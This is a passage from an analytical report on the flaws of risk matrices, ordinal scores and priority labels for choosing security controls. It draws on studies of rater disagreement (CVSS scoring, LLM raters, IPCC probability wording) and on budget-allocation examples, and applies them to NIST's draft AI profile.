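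Vatanpour and colleagues measured the correlation between severity and frequency for twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. They rated severity on a scale from 10 to 100,000 and found a rank correlation of −0.81. Yet the matrix did not rate any of these infections above one with a higher risk. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a risk of 90 on their scale, and the largest risk among the infections rated low was 3. A reversal appeared only when they added four hypothetical hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their risks of 0.21 and 0.50 were lower than those of some real infections rated low.

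They concluded that Cox's concern was valid in theory but limited in practice for this case. The test was mild because hardly any of the infections rated above low, so the ratings had few chances to go wrong. The data gave much clearer evidence of range compression, where risks that differ greatly in size get the same rating. The infections rated low ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

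### Thirty papers from the oil and gas industry

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2013), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, looked at how engineers build risk matrices in practice. They searched a petroleum engineering database and found 407 papers since 2000 that mentioned the matrices. They kept the papers that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, then removed repeated examples, which left 30. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, the matrix could rate an outcome yellow even if its expected loss was larger than that of any outcome rated red.

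Thomas and colleagues take their main example from a published drilling assessment with three possible outcomes. The probability and consequence scales each have six levels, and the risk score is the probability score multiplied by the consequence score. Most of the 30 papers gave the worst category the highest number, but five numbered the categories the other way, so a low score meant a serious risk. The expected losses below use the midpoints that Thomas and colleagues chose for each range of losses.

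| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3m | $1.20m | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5m | $1.25m | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50m | $2.50m | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

If 6 is worst, the loss of drilling fluid has top priority and the blowout comes last. If 1 is worst, the blowout has top priority, even though the engineers' beliefs about the well are the same.

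When a team multiplies two scores, the resulting priorities can depend on which end of the scale is numbered 1. Reversing a six-level scale turns a score of x into 7 − x. If the team added its two scores, a and b, reversing both scales would change the total from a + b to 14 − (a + b), which turns the list upside down but leaves the priorities the same. The product changes from ab to 49 − 7(a + b) + ab, which can change the outcomes' order of priority.

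Adding the scores would therefore fix this fault, but the ranking here would be wrong. The drilling fluid would total 9 and each of the others 8, so the outcome with the smallest expected loss would still come first.

The boundaries between categories turned out to be just as influential. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability boundary at 1 per cent and made each later boundary a fixed multiple of the one before. They then varied the multiple. These are the scores with 6 as the worst level:

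| Multiple | Loss of drilling fluid | Loss of well control | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 2.20 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 24 | 20 | 18 |

Loss of well control comes first in the top row and last in the middle row because a boundary near 10 per cent moved by less than one percentage point. A matrix designer would have no reason to prefer 2.15 to 2.20.

They also measured how badly scores distort relative size. In the drilling matrix, the midpoint of the third loss category is $625,000 and that of the fourth is $3 million, an increase of 380 per cent, while the score rises from 3 to 4, an increase of 33 per cent. Dividing the first increase by the second gives a "lie factor" of 11.4. An undistorted scale would have a factor of 1. Nine papers gave enough numbers for the calculation, and all had a factor above 1 on at least one axis. This is a fair criticism of anyone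 who multiplies the scores or reads a 4 as a third more than a 3, but less fair to someone who knows that each level stands for several times the loss of the level below.

The top category causes a different problem because it has no upper limit. Any loss above $20 million counts as catastrophic, so a $20 million accident gets the same score as one that costs $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout. An AI developer's matrix could easily have the same problem if its scale ended at "over $10 million", which might put the theft of a model's weights in the same category as an embarrassing data leak.

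These papers show that advocates of matrices build poor ones, but they don't show that any drilling team made a worse decision because of one. Thomas and colleagues found no published study in which matrices improved decisions, but they accept that using one may be better than doing nothing, since it gets people to discuss the risks.

### Why multiplying scores has no defined meaning

Multiplying two positions in a ranking gives a number with no unit, unlike multiplying a probability by a sum of money, which gives an expected loss in money. The most widespread example of multiplying rankings is failure mode and effects analysis, which manufacturers and hospitals use to look for ways a product or process could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000.

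The risk priority number, which is the product of a failure's severity, occurrence and detection scores, fails Stevens's test for ordinal scores because renumbering the levels without changing their order can change which failure ranks highest. Suppose failure A scores 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, giving 90, while failure B scores 5, 4 and 5, giving 100. B ranks higher. If the top two severity levels are renumbered from 9 and 10 to 12 and 15, the levels stay in the same order, but A now scores 120 and ranks above B.

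*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) lists further technical faults, including large gaps in the scale and uneven sensitivity to small changes. Making a failure one point harder to detect raises the risk priority number (RPN) by 1 if severity and occurrence both score 1, but by 100 if both score 10.

Very different failures can also get the same score. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares two failures that both score 120. One threatens life or limb but is easy to detect (10 × 6 × 2), while the other is barely noticeable to customers but very hard to detect (2 × 6 × 10).

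In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies published a joint handbook that included an alternative called Action Priority. Teams look up the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, and the table returns High, Medium or Low. In the example above, the dangerous failure is rated High and the barely noticeable one Low. High means the team must act or record a strong reason why its existing measures are enough.

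Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to compare the two methods, using a risk priority number of 100 as the threshold for action. Of the 3,199 combinations rated High, 249 fell below that threshold, while 625 combinations rated Low met or exceeded it. Changing methods would therefore add some failures to the list for action and remove others, but the simulation cannot show which list would prevent more harm.

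A lookup table avoids the objection that multiplying ordinal scores is meaningless, because its designers assign a priority to each combination of scores directly. Renumbering the scores does not change the priorities as long as the table is renumbered to match. The same is true of a risk matrix whose owner colours each cell by judgement, though the colours may still be badly chosen.

More generally, a ranking that disagrees with expected loss may not be a mistake. Wall argues that risk depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, as well as on its probability and size. A company that would go bankrupt after a blowout may reasonably rank it above a string of smaller losses with the same expected cost. But the company should choose that weighting deliberately, and the engineers who numbered their scales from 1 to 6, or from 6 to 1, were not deciding how much weight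 to give bankruptcy.

### Borders, uncertainty and mixed scales

Krisper collects 24 problems with risk matrices, several of which arise before anyone combines the scores. One is that a small difference near the border between two categories can have a large effect. Under the car safety standard ISO 26262, engineers add up scores for severity, exposure and controllability. A total of 10 puts a hazard in class D, the strictest, and 9 puts it in class C. Krisper estimates that dropping from D to C halves the development effort. The class may depend on whether drivers meet a situation "a few times a year" or "once a month or more", and the standard's examples don't make clear where something that happens eight times a year belongs.

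Sorting risks into categories also hides how sure the expert was. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI agent leaking data at 12 per cent and is confident, while another thinks it could be anything from 1 to 40 per cent. If both choose the category for 10 to 20 per cent, their ratings look the same. The category makes the first estimate vaguer and the second more precise. A manager who sees only the second expert's rating cannot tell that the risk needs more investigation before anyone spends money on it.

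The two axes may also use different kinds of steps. For example, each severity level might be ten times worse than the last, while each likelihood level adds 20 percentage points. Moving up one level on either axis adds the same amount to the score, but going from 60 to 80 per cent likelihood raises the expected loss by a third, while going up one severity level multiplies it by ten.

Krisper notes that teams seldom discover such errors, because years can pass between an assessment and the event, and by then the assessors may have left. He accepts that methods using real numbers have the same problem. With enough forecasts, though, someone can check whether events given a 12 per cent chance happened about 12 per cent of the time, which is much harder to do for events rated "orange".

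### How much better design can fix

Defenders of matrices generally accept the mathematics and argue that careful design removes much of the damage. Their strongest argument is for logarithmic categories, where each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) uses a hypothetical example to show that such a matrix better separates hazards that differ greatly in size.

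Logarithmic scales also make it valid to add likelihood and severity levels. Risk is likelihood times severity, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if each level stands for a tenfold increase, the sum of the two levels approximates the logarithm of the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* describes an International Maritime Organization index that works this way. The cells on each diagonal have the same total and cover the same range of risk.

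The possible errors then have known limits. With tenfold levels on both axes, the largest risk in a cell is a hundred times the smallest, as the Ministry of Defence acknowledges. Two risks can still be ranked in the wrong order, but only if their totals differ by one. Suppose one kind of AI failure happens nine times a year and costs $90,000 each time, and another happens 1.1 times a year and costs $110,000 each time. If the cost levels change at $100,000, the second failure gets the higher total, although its expected harm is $121,000 a year against $810,000 for the first. In such a reversal, the larger risk is never more than ten times the smaller. If the totals differ by two or more, the higher total always belongs to the larger risk. These guarantees require correct estimates and categories with limits at both ends. If the category for the worst outcomes has no upper limit, the guarantees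 fail for risks in that category, which is where a tail risk would fall.

Some users calculate the risk before placing it in the matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues describe guidance for drinking water in Alberta, Canada, where numerical scores and a set formula determine where each risk goes. They think this probably prevents results that are worse than random, provided that the scores are valid. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) derives several levels of public warning from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity, and includes a method for evaluating the warnings afterwards. This would be a sound way to use a matrix, but it depends on good forecasts, which weather services have and a company deploying a new kind of AI agent probably lacks.

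Presentation can be improved too, though people still make mistakes when comparing risks. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet on risk communication, describes a matrix whose cells grow larger as the risk increases, a design the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. In the centre's study, people using this design answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

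Other defenders of risk matrices point to how people use the results. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that people should use a matrix to support a decision, not to make it, and that whether a risk ranks third or fourth hardly matters if both need attention. Talbot, who helped build a commercial risk assessment platform, also stresses the need to describe risks precisely. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean espionage or a briefcase stolen from a car, and no single rating makes sense for both.

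This is good advice, and it addresses much of the criticism when a team uses the matrix only to decide what to examine more closely. The Ministry of Defence also recommends using a matrix as a "coarse sift" early in a project, and warns against relying on one alone for complex or high-consequence issues.

A tool that reports one risk as $121,000 and another as $810,000 distinguishes them, even if both figures are uncertain, so Talbot goes too far in claiming that any risk assessment tool can give identical ratings to different risks. Adding and multiplying scores can also lead to different priorities, contrary to his claim. A risk with scores of 1 and 5 ranks above one with scores of 2 and 3 if the team adds them (6 to 5), but below it if the team multiplies them (5 to 6).

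Better categories also do little to reduce disagreement among the people assigning them. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that ratings of hazards in public leisure activities remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection.

A careful designer can eliminate inconsistent colours, arithmetic on ranks, mismatched axes and rankings that depend on which end of the scale is 1. Logarithmic levels with firm limits keep reversals modest. But risks within a category still differ, ratings still jump at the borders between categories, and information about uncertainty is still lost. More levels would reduce the differences within each category, but experts would have to make finer judgements, and the matrix would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

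### What carries over to labels on controls

Range compression applies to priority labels because it occurs whenever many items share a few categories. Even if every label in the Secure column of NIST's draft were correct, 36 per cent of all pairs of outcomes would share a label, and a reader could not tell from the labels which of the two to choose.

How much is lost depends on how widely outcomes at the same level differ in the harm they prevent, which the draft gives no way to estimate. Suppose one level 1 outcome would prevent $50,000 of harm a year at a particular company and another would prevent $5 million. If the company can afford both, it loses nothing from the shared label. If it can afford only five of the 23 level 1 outcomes under Secure, it might follow the labels faithfully and still leave out the one worth $5 million.

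NIST describes its levels as expert judgements and gives no formula for combining likelihood with severity, so Cox's results about multiplying two axes do not apply in the same way. If experts rank quantities correctly on a single scale, they will not put a smaller one above a larger one, however coarse the scale is. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 10 per cent figure or the "worse than useless" example against the draft. The draft's labels may still be in the wrong order, but showing that would take evidence about outcomes.

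The results would apply if an organisation built its control labels from a matrix, for example by rating each AI risk by colour and giving every control the colour of the risk it addresses. Any reversal in the matrix would carry over to the labels. The method would also add a new kind of compression, since a control that removes 2 per cent of a red risk would get the same label as one that removes 90 per cent.

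How finely someone divides a list also affects the labels that controls receive. The Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", where an analyst defines one safety issue as several accidents, each appearing to carry less risk. NIST's outcome on managing identities and credentials covers 14 controls and has a 1 under Secure. If NIST had labelled those controls one by one, each would probably have removed less risk than the group, and some might have received a 2 or a 3. Two organisations could agree about every risk and still produce different labels because one divided its controls more finely.

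Labels would be more informative if each one stood for a numerical range. An organisation could reserve level 1 for controls it expects to prevent between $1 million and $10 million of harm a year, level 2 for $100,000 to $1 million, and so on, with a separate estimate for anything above the top limit. If the estimates were right, the harm prevented by two controls with the same label could differ by no more than a factor of ten. The organisation could also use later evidence to check whether a label was right.

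## How people assign and interpret the same label

A priority label affects spending in two steps. An expert assigns it, then a manager, often in another organisation, reads it and acts on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts choose the right label for 80 per cent of controls and managers read a label as intended 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps go right for only 64 per cent of controls. A better scale does little for the other 36 per cent unless it also changes how people apply and read the labels.

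### Security professionals scoring the same flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is widely used to rate the severity of software flaws. The rater answers eight questions, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Each score falls into one of five levels: None, Low, Medium, High or Critical. Two people who give the same answers always get the same level.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. They focused on three questions that experienced raters had called troublesome, and compared the answers with the official documentation.

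| Question | Flaw | Official answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over a network or locally? | Google Chrome | Network | About 70% |
| | Adobe Acrobat | Local | About 60% |
| Must the victim do something? | Malicious link | Yes | 76% |
| | Malicious code stored on a web page | Yes | 58% |
| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Two web page flaws | Yes | About 40% |
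| | Three other flaws | No | About 60% |

Raters did worst on the last question. For each flaw, about 60 per cent of them answered no, whether the official answer was yes or no, so the group's answers hardly differed between the two cases.

One answer can change the level. Suppose an attacker can store malicious code on a web page without an account. The code runs in visitors' browsers and does limited damage to the secrecy and accuracy of their data. The documentation counts visiting the page as an action by the victim, so the score is 6.1, or Medium. A rater who disagreed on that point alone would get 7.2, or High.

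Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally rated. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed severity level, and 68 per cent of these participants changed at least one of their two ratings. Severity rose in 27 cases and fell in 24, so the group had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement, since Wunder and colleagues chose contested questions and then repeated some of the flaws that had divided people most. In practice, coworkers also review many scores. But an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which drew seven of its ten flaws at random, found that 38 per cent of ratings differed in severity from those in the US national database.

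Years of experience with CVSS had no detectable effect on accuracy, although people who consulted the documentation while scoring did better. About 30 per cent of participants had never read it. One participant chose an answer just to force the score down to Low, because answering honestly gave a score that seemed too high.

### Experts rating AI harms and safeguards

Some AI harms are harder to rate than software flaws because experts disagree about what good behaviour would be. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of harm. They all used the same detailed rubric, after spending 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their differences.

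Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range only to 0.22–0.56. The typical deviation was about half a point, which is modest in absolute terms but large compared with the differences between replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention disorders.

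Raters disagreed most about whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. When one psychiatrist gave a reply a 4, another nearly always gave it a 2. In interviews, the stricter one said that a chatbot had to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one accepted a reply that suggested professional help. Both had read the rubric, but they disagreed on principle, so more practice would probably not have resolved the difference.

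The psychiatrists' ratings for severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they made one overall judgement of danger and used it for both ratings. NIST could have the same problem if it asked experts to rate importance and urgency separately to clarify its labels.

There is less evidence on how experts rate safeguards than on how they rate harms. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 expert survey, found strong support for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information across all the risks it covered. Opinions on some other measures varied with the risk. For disruption of critical sectors, more than half of the experts supported most of the measures. Such broad support helps defend the measures in general, but it is little help to a team that can implement only a few.

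### Language models as raters

A company with one security officer might ask a language model to adapt NIST's 318 labels to its own systems. The closest tests of this again involve rating software flaws. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 bug bounty reports for which the software's owners and the reporters had already agreed a CVSS rating. With prompting alone, the best models matched the agreed level for just under 50 per cent of reports, compared with 39 per cent for a program that always answers "Medium".

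Most of the errors overrated the report, and every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45 per cent of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports. Feng and colleagues suggest that this happens because a high rating needs only one plausible route to serious damage, while a low rating needs evidence that no such route exists. Reviewers could easily overrate safety controls in the same way, since they can nearly always imagine an incident that a given control would have prevented. If most controls then got the top label, it would no longer help anyone choose between them.

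The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old, and the agreed ratings are open to dispute. Feng and colleagues used four reports in a closer case study, and three of them had two published ratings that differed.

A model can also assign a severity label that does not match its own score. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) compared the severity level an untuned model gave with the level implied by its score, and the two matched in 37 per cent of cases. An organisation can avoid this particular error by using ordinary software to derive the label from the score.

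In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on more than 31,000 flaws and found that combining the models' answers improved the results only slightly. The models tended to get many of the same flaws wrong.

Newer models have done much better with a more precise scale. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) used three leading models to grade the harm done by AI agents on a scale based on the agents' actions. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, all three gave a 4 instead of a 6 to every case in which a later step made an earlier harmful action worse. Checking agreement alone would not have revealed this error, because all three models made it.

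### Whether raters favour the middle

People are often said to avoid the ends of a rating scale. If they do, they will rate both very valuable and nearly useless controls "Moderate". In NIST's draft, the middle label, 2, is the most common one under Defend and Thwart, but not under Secure. These counts can't show whether raters avoided the extremes, because many outcomes may deserve a 2. Testing for bias requires an independent measure of each outcome's correct priority.

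Feng and colleagues had such a measure, and the direction of the bias depended on the rater. The language models tended to rate severity too high. Simpler programs, which predicted severity from the words in a report, rated between 151 and 183 of the 240 reports Medium, when only 94 were, and never correctly identified a Critical one. Human raters may also choose the middle of the scale when they have little information, but one of the psychiatrists settled below it, giving 92 per cent of replies a 2 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear.

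A middle rating can also hide a disagreement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, using standard definitions. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They rated how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users and developers, were to 24 risks. The experts reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in 14 per cent of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable".

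Some of this contrast follows from how medians work. The median can be the top rating only if at least half of the experts choose it, but it can be "moderately" even if hardly anyone chooses that. This is still a problem for anyone who uses the result. If half of a committee would give a control a 1, the other half would give it a 3, and they publish a 2, the label matches nobody's opinion. Commenters asked NIST how its drafters had set the priorities, and an answer would help readers tell a shared judgement from a compromise.

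### How readers interpret probability words

Climate science provides the best-known evidence on how readers interpret official labels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, attaches numerical meanings to seven phrases, such as "virtually certain" for a probability above 99 per cent. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages.

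Only 27 per cent of interpretations matched the official meanings, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the study. When the numbers appeared with the words, the figure rose to 40 per cent, so most interpretations were still wrong.

According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. For instance, someone who takes "virtually certain" to mean 85 per cent allows a 15 per cent chance that the event won't happen, when the scientists meant less than 1 per cent. Readers' interpretations were closer to the official ones in countries where people were more worried about climate change, so existing opinions may have influenced them. A manager who thinks warnings about AI are exaggerated might likewise take "High" to mean something milder than its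 author intended.

For a priority scale, mistakes about order matter more than mistakes about size. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the meanings people gave to different phrases overlapped a good deal, and that in one study people reversed the intended order of some phrases. Giving readers a conversion table reduced the inconsistency only slightly.

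### Experiments on the design of risk matrices

The UK government's National Risk Register places each risk on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact. The 2017 edition numbered the likelihood levels 1 to 5, although each level is about five times as likely as the one below. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised experiments to test which designs helped the public read such a grid.

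The harder questions required people to compare changes in risk, as anyone choosing between two safeguards must. For example, a flood defence that moves a risk from the fourth likelihood level to the third might reduce its probability by 12 percentage points, from about 15 per cent to 3 per cent. A move from the second level to the first might reduce it by only half a percentage point, although both changes look like one step on the grid.

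In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard grid, a grid with square cells, a grid whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. Average scores ranged only from 7.2 to 7.75 out of 18. Only the grid with growing cells clearly beat the text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the numbers on the axes. Some people saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Some had the explanations in a separate key, while others had them next to the levels. These were the average scores out of 18:

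| Numbers on the axes | Explanations | Standard grid | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Next to the levels | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Next to the levels | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Using larger numbers on the axis raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39. Most of the gain remained when Sutherland and colleagues excluded the questions that people could answer by reading those numbers off the axis. Growing cells added little, so the larger numbers used with that design mostly explain the score of 11 out of 18 that the Winton Centre reports for it. Even a paragraph of text with the larger numbers produced better scores than a grid numbered 1 to 5.

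Everyone in the second experiment was told that each level was five times the one below. People with the 1 to 5 numbering still got more than half of the harder questions wrong, even though they had the information they needed. Participants also slightly preferred reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood when both cost the same, and no design affected this preference.

The participants were members of the public, most of whom had never used a risk matrix. Those who had used one did comparatively well with the standard design, so professionals might gain less from the change.

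### Two readings of "Foundational"

Readers may take NIST's third and lowest priority label, "Foundational", to mean "build this first". This is an inference from studies of other labels, since none of these experiments used NIST's wording. It is plausible because people in the probability studies relied on their own sense of a familiar word even when the official meaning was available.

The number beside the word should help, but it may not make the label's rank clear. In most of the oil industry matrices that Thomas and colleagues examined, the highest number marked the worst risk. A manager used to that convention might see "3 (Foundational)" as the top of the scale.

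A company that can implement only ten of the outcomes under Secure would choose all ten from the 23 labelled 1 if it read the scale as NIST intends, but from the 50 labelled 3 if it took "Foundational" to mean "first".

A company that had neglected the standard security work behind many of the 3s under Secure might reduce its risk more by misreading the label than by following it, but a company with a mature programme would be more likely to waste money by misreading it. NIST could find out how common the misreading is by giving managers a page of the profile and asking which outcomes they would fund first.

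### How far better definitions help

One remedy is to define the labels more carefully, and there is good evidence that this can work. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) compared short and long definitions of harmful content in chatbot conversations. Their long definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines and includes rulings on difficult cases. When two models judged whether someone intended harassment, the long definition cut their disagreements from 22.9 to 0.4 per thousand conversations.

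People had more trouble than models with the long definitions. On a separate set of conversations, three human annotators were not unanimous about non-violent crime in 301 cases per thousand, compared with 84 for three models using the same text. For harassment, the figures were 43 for people and 38 for models. Some annotators chose a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition they were given. Berlin and Swanda did not test the short definitions on people, so the long ones may still have helped people agree.

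The models also differed in how cautious they were. The definitions required a "HIGH" or "MODERATE" stance, but neither word specified how suspicious to be of the user, so two models given the same word could produce different decisions in a borderline case. NIST's "High" and "Moderate" are similarly ambiguous, since an outcome can be critical to one organisation and marginal to another.

Definitions seem to work best when they refer to something a rater can observe. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used models to judge medical advice written by AI. The judges agreed fairly well (alphas between 0.53 and 0.71) on categories that particular words identify, such as dosage. They agreed less on overconfident claims (0.31) and high-alert medication (0.19), which require clinical judgement.

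NIST could therefore make its labels more consistent by tying them to facts. For example, it might reserve level 1 for outcomes whose failure would let an outsider alter a model or take control of an agent. Experts would probably apply that rule similarly, but they could still all set the wrong priorities, because the rule doesn't account for how likely such a failure is or how much of the risk a particular control would remove.

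The person spending the money also needs to see the definition. Labels often appear in spreadsheets and budget requests without their definitions, and many CVSS users had never opened the manual. The matrix experiments suggest putting more of the meaning into the label itself. In recommendations to the IPCC (2016), Budescu proposed letting authors print a narrower range beside a word when the data justified it, such as "Likely (65%–75%)". A priority label that stands for a range of prevented harm could likewise include that range.

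*Verbal probabilities* notes that many organisations prefer words because numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. This is a fair concern for AI risks, where an honest range might run from $10,000 to $10 million. But a manager could at least see from the width of the range that the estimate was weak.

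## Why the highest-priority control may not be the best use of the budget

Even if experts assign every label correctly and managers read it as intended, spending in label order can produce a poor plan because the labels leave out cost. The team may be able to remove more risk by spending the same money on several cheaper controls than on the most valuable one.

### Choosing a set of controls

Suppose a team has a budget of B. Control i costs cᵢ and removes bᵢ of expected harm, and xᵢ is 1 if the team buys it and 0 if it doesn't. The team wants to

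maximise b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

while keeping c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B.

Mathematicians call choosing controls within a fixed budget a knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to pack in a bag that can carry only so much weight. The basic version assumes that the controls' benefits add up, which isn't true when one control needs another to work.

The example below uses the priority labels that NIST's draft gives, under Secure, to the outcomes these controls serve. The costs and benefits are invented, and the budget is 10.

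| Control | Label | Cost | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: identity system for AI agents | High | 10 | 40 |
| B: login with a second proof of identity | Foundational | 3 | 18 |
| C: automatic software updates | Foundational | 3 | 16 |
| D: tested backups | Moderate | 4 | 14 |

A team that follows the labels spends its whole budget of 10 on A and removes 40 units of harm. Buying B, C and D would also cost 10 but would remove 48.

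The team would make the same choice even if the labels ranked the controls correctly. D now ranks above B and C although it removes less harm than either. If B and C were Moderate and D were Foundational, every label would match the size of the control's benefit, but the team would still buy A and remove 40 units.

Organisations that lack cheap, familiar controls are probably the most exposed to this problem. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices on a large scale. The devices reportedly had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (the login in row B). The incident shows that AI-enabled attackers still exploit missing ordinary defences, but one incident can't show how much harm multi-factor authentication prevents per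 dollar.

### When label order gives the best plan

Label order does work in some circumstances. The simplest is a budget that covers everything, in which case the labels affect only the timing.

Funding controls in order of their priority labels also works if controls with higher labels remove more harm and cost no more than those below them. A team could then replace any lower-ranked control in its plan with a higher-ranked one and lose nothing. The budget must also run out exactly at the end of a level, or the controls in the last level funded must be equally good, because the labels don't rank controls within a level.

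Costs matter less when the top control removes more harm than all the lower ones combined. If A removed 50 units of harm instead of 40, it would remove more than B, C and D together, and the team should buy it even though it takes the whole budget. This could easily happen with a tail risk, since a control that halves the chance of a catastrophe may be worth more than everything else on the list. A control that addresses the same catastrophe but barely reduces its probability may not be.

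Finally, the experts could have taken cost into account when setting the labels. If the labels ranked controls by harm removed per dollar, and each control cost little compared with the budget, working down the list would usually give a good plan. NIST's labels leave out difficulty, and the draft gives no figures a team could use to check whether any of the other conditions holds.

### Harm removed per unit of cost

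A better rule is to divide each control's benefit by its cost and fund the control with the highest result first. In the example, B removes 6 units of harm per unit of cost, C removes 5.3, A removes 4 and D removes 3.5. If a plan funds A but not B, moving some of the money from A to B would remove more harm. When a team can buy any fraction of a control, funding controls in this order removes the most harm the budget allows.

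However, most controls must be funded in full or not at all, and then the rule can fail. The table shows the harm removed at several budgets, assuming that a team skips any control it can't afford and moves to the next one on the list. When B and C share a label, the team picks B.

| Budget | In label order | By harm removed per unit of cost | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | D: 14 | B, C: 34 | B, C: 34 |
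| 10 | A: 40 | B, C, D: 48 | B, C, D: 48 |
| 13 | A, B: 58 | B, C, D: 48 | A, B: 58 |
| 16 | A, D: 54 | A, B, C: 74 | A, B, C: 74 |
| 20 | All four: 88 | All four: 88 | All four: 88 |

With a budget of 13, a team that follows the ratio rule buys B and C, cannot afford A with the remaining 7, and buys D instead. A team that follows the labels happens to choose the best plan. But when the budget rises to 16, the team that follows the labels removes less harm than before, because it can now afford D and then has too little left for B.

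No fixed ranking could be right at every budget. The best plan for a budget of 10 leaves out A, but the best plan for 13 includes A and drops C and D. A team that receives extra money halfway through the year may therefore have already bought the wrong controls.

Suppose the team follows the ratio rule down the list until it reaches a control it can't afford. The best plan can beat the controls already chosen by at most the benefit of that one control, because everything chosen so far offers at least as much benefit per dollar as anything left on the list. The possible loss is slight if the team has bought thirty small controls, but it can be large if the team has bought only one or two. In that case, the team should compare a few whole plans before it spends anything. A computer can quickly check every combination of the 23 outcomes labelled 1 under Secure, since there are only about 8.4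 million.

### Cox on priorities and budgets

Cox argued in his 2008 paper on risk matrices that a matrix's categories cannot support effective spending on countermeasures. A matrix rates the risk, but a budget decision also depends on how much of that risk a countermeasure would remove and what it would cost. Two red risks may look the same on the matrix even if spending $10,000 would eliminate one and spending $1 million would hardly affect the other.

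Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, used simulations to compare ways of choosing which risks to reduce, including common formulas such as probability times impact. The test conditions favoured the formulas, because the inputs were independent and evenly spread and the opportunities to reduce risk did not interact. Even so, plans based on the simple formulas could achieve as little as 60 per cent of the risk reduction of the best plan for the same money. Plans based on risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 per cent, except at the smallest budgets, which covered very few risks.

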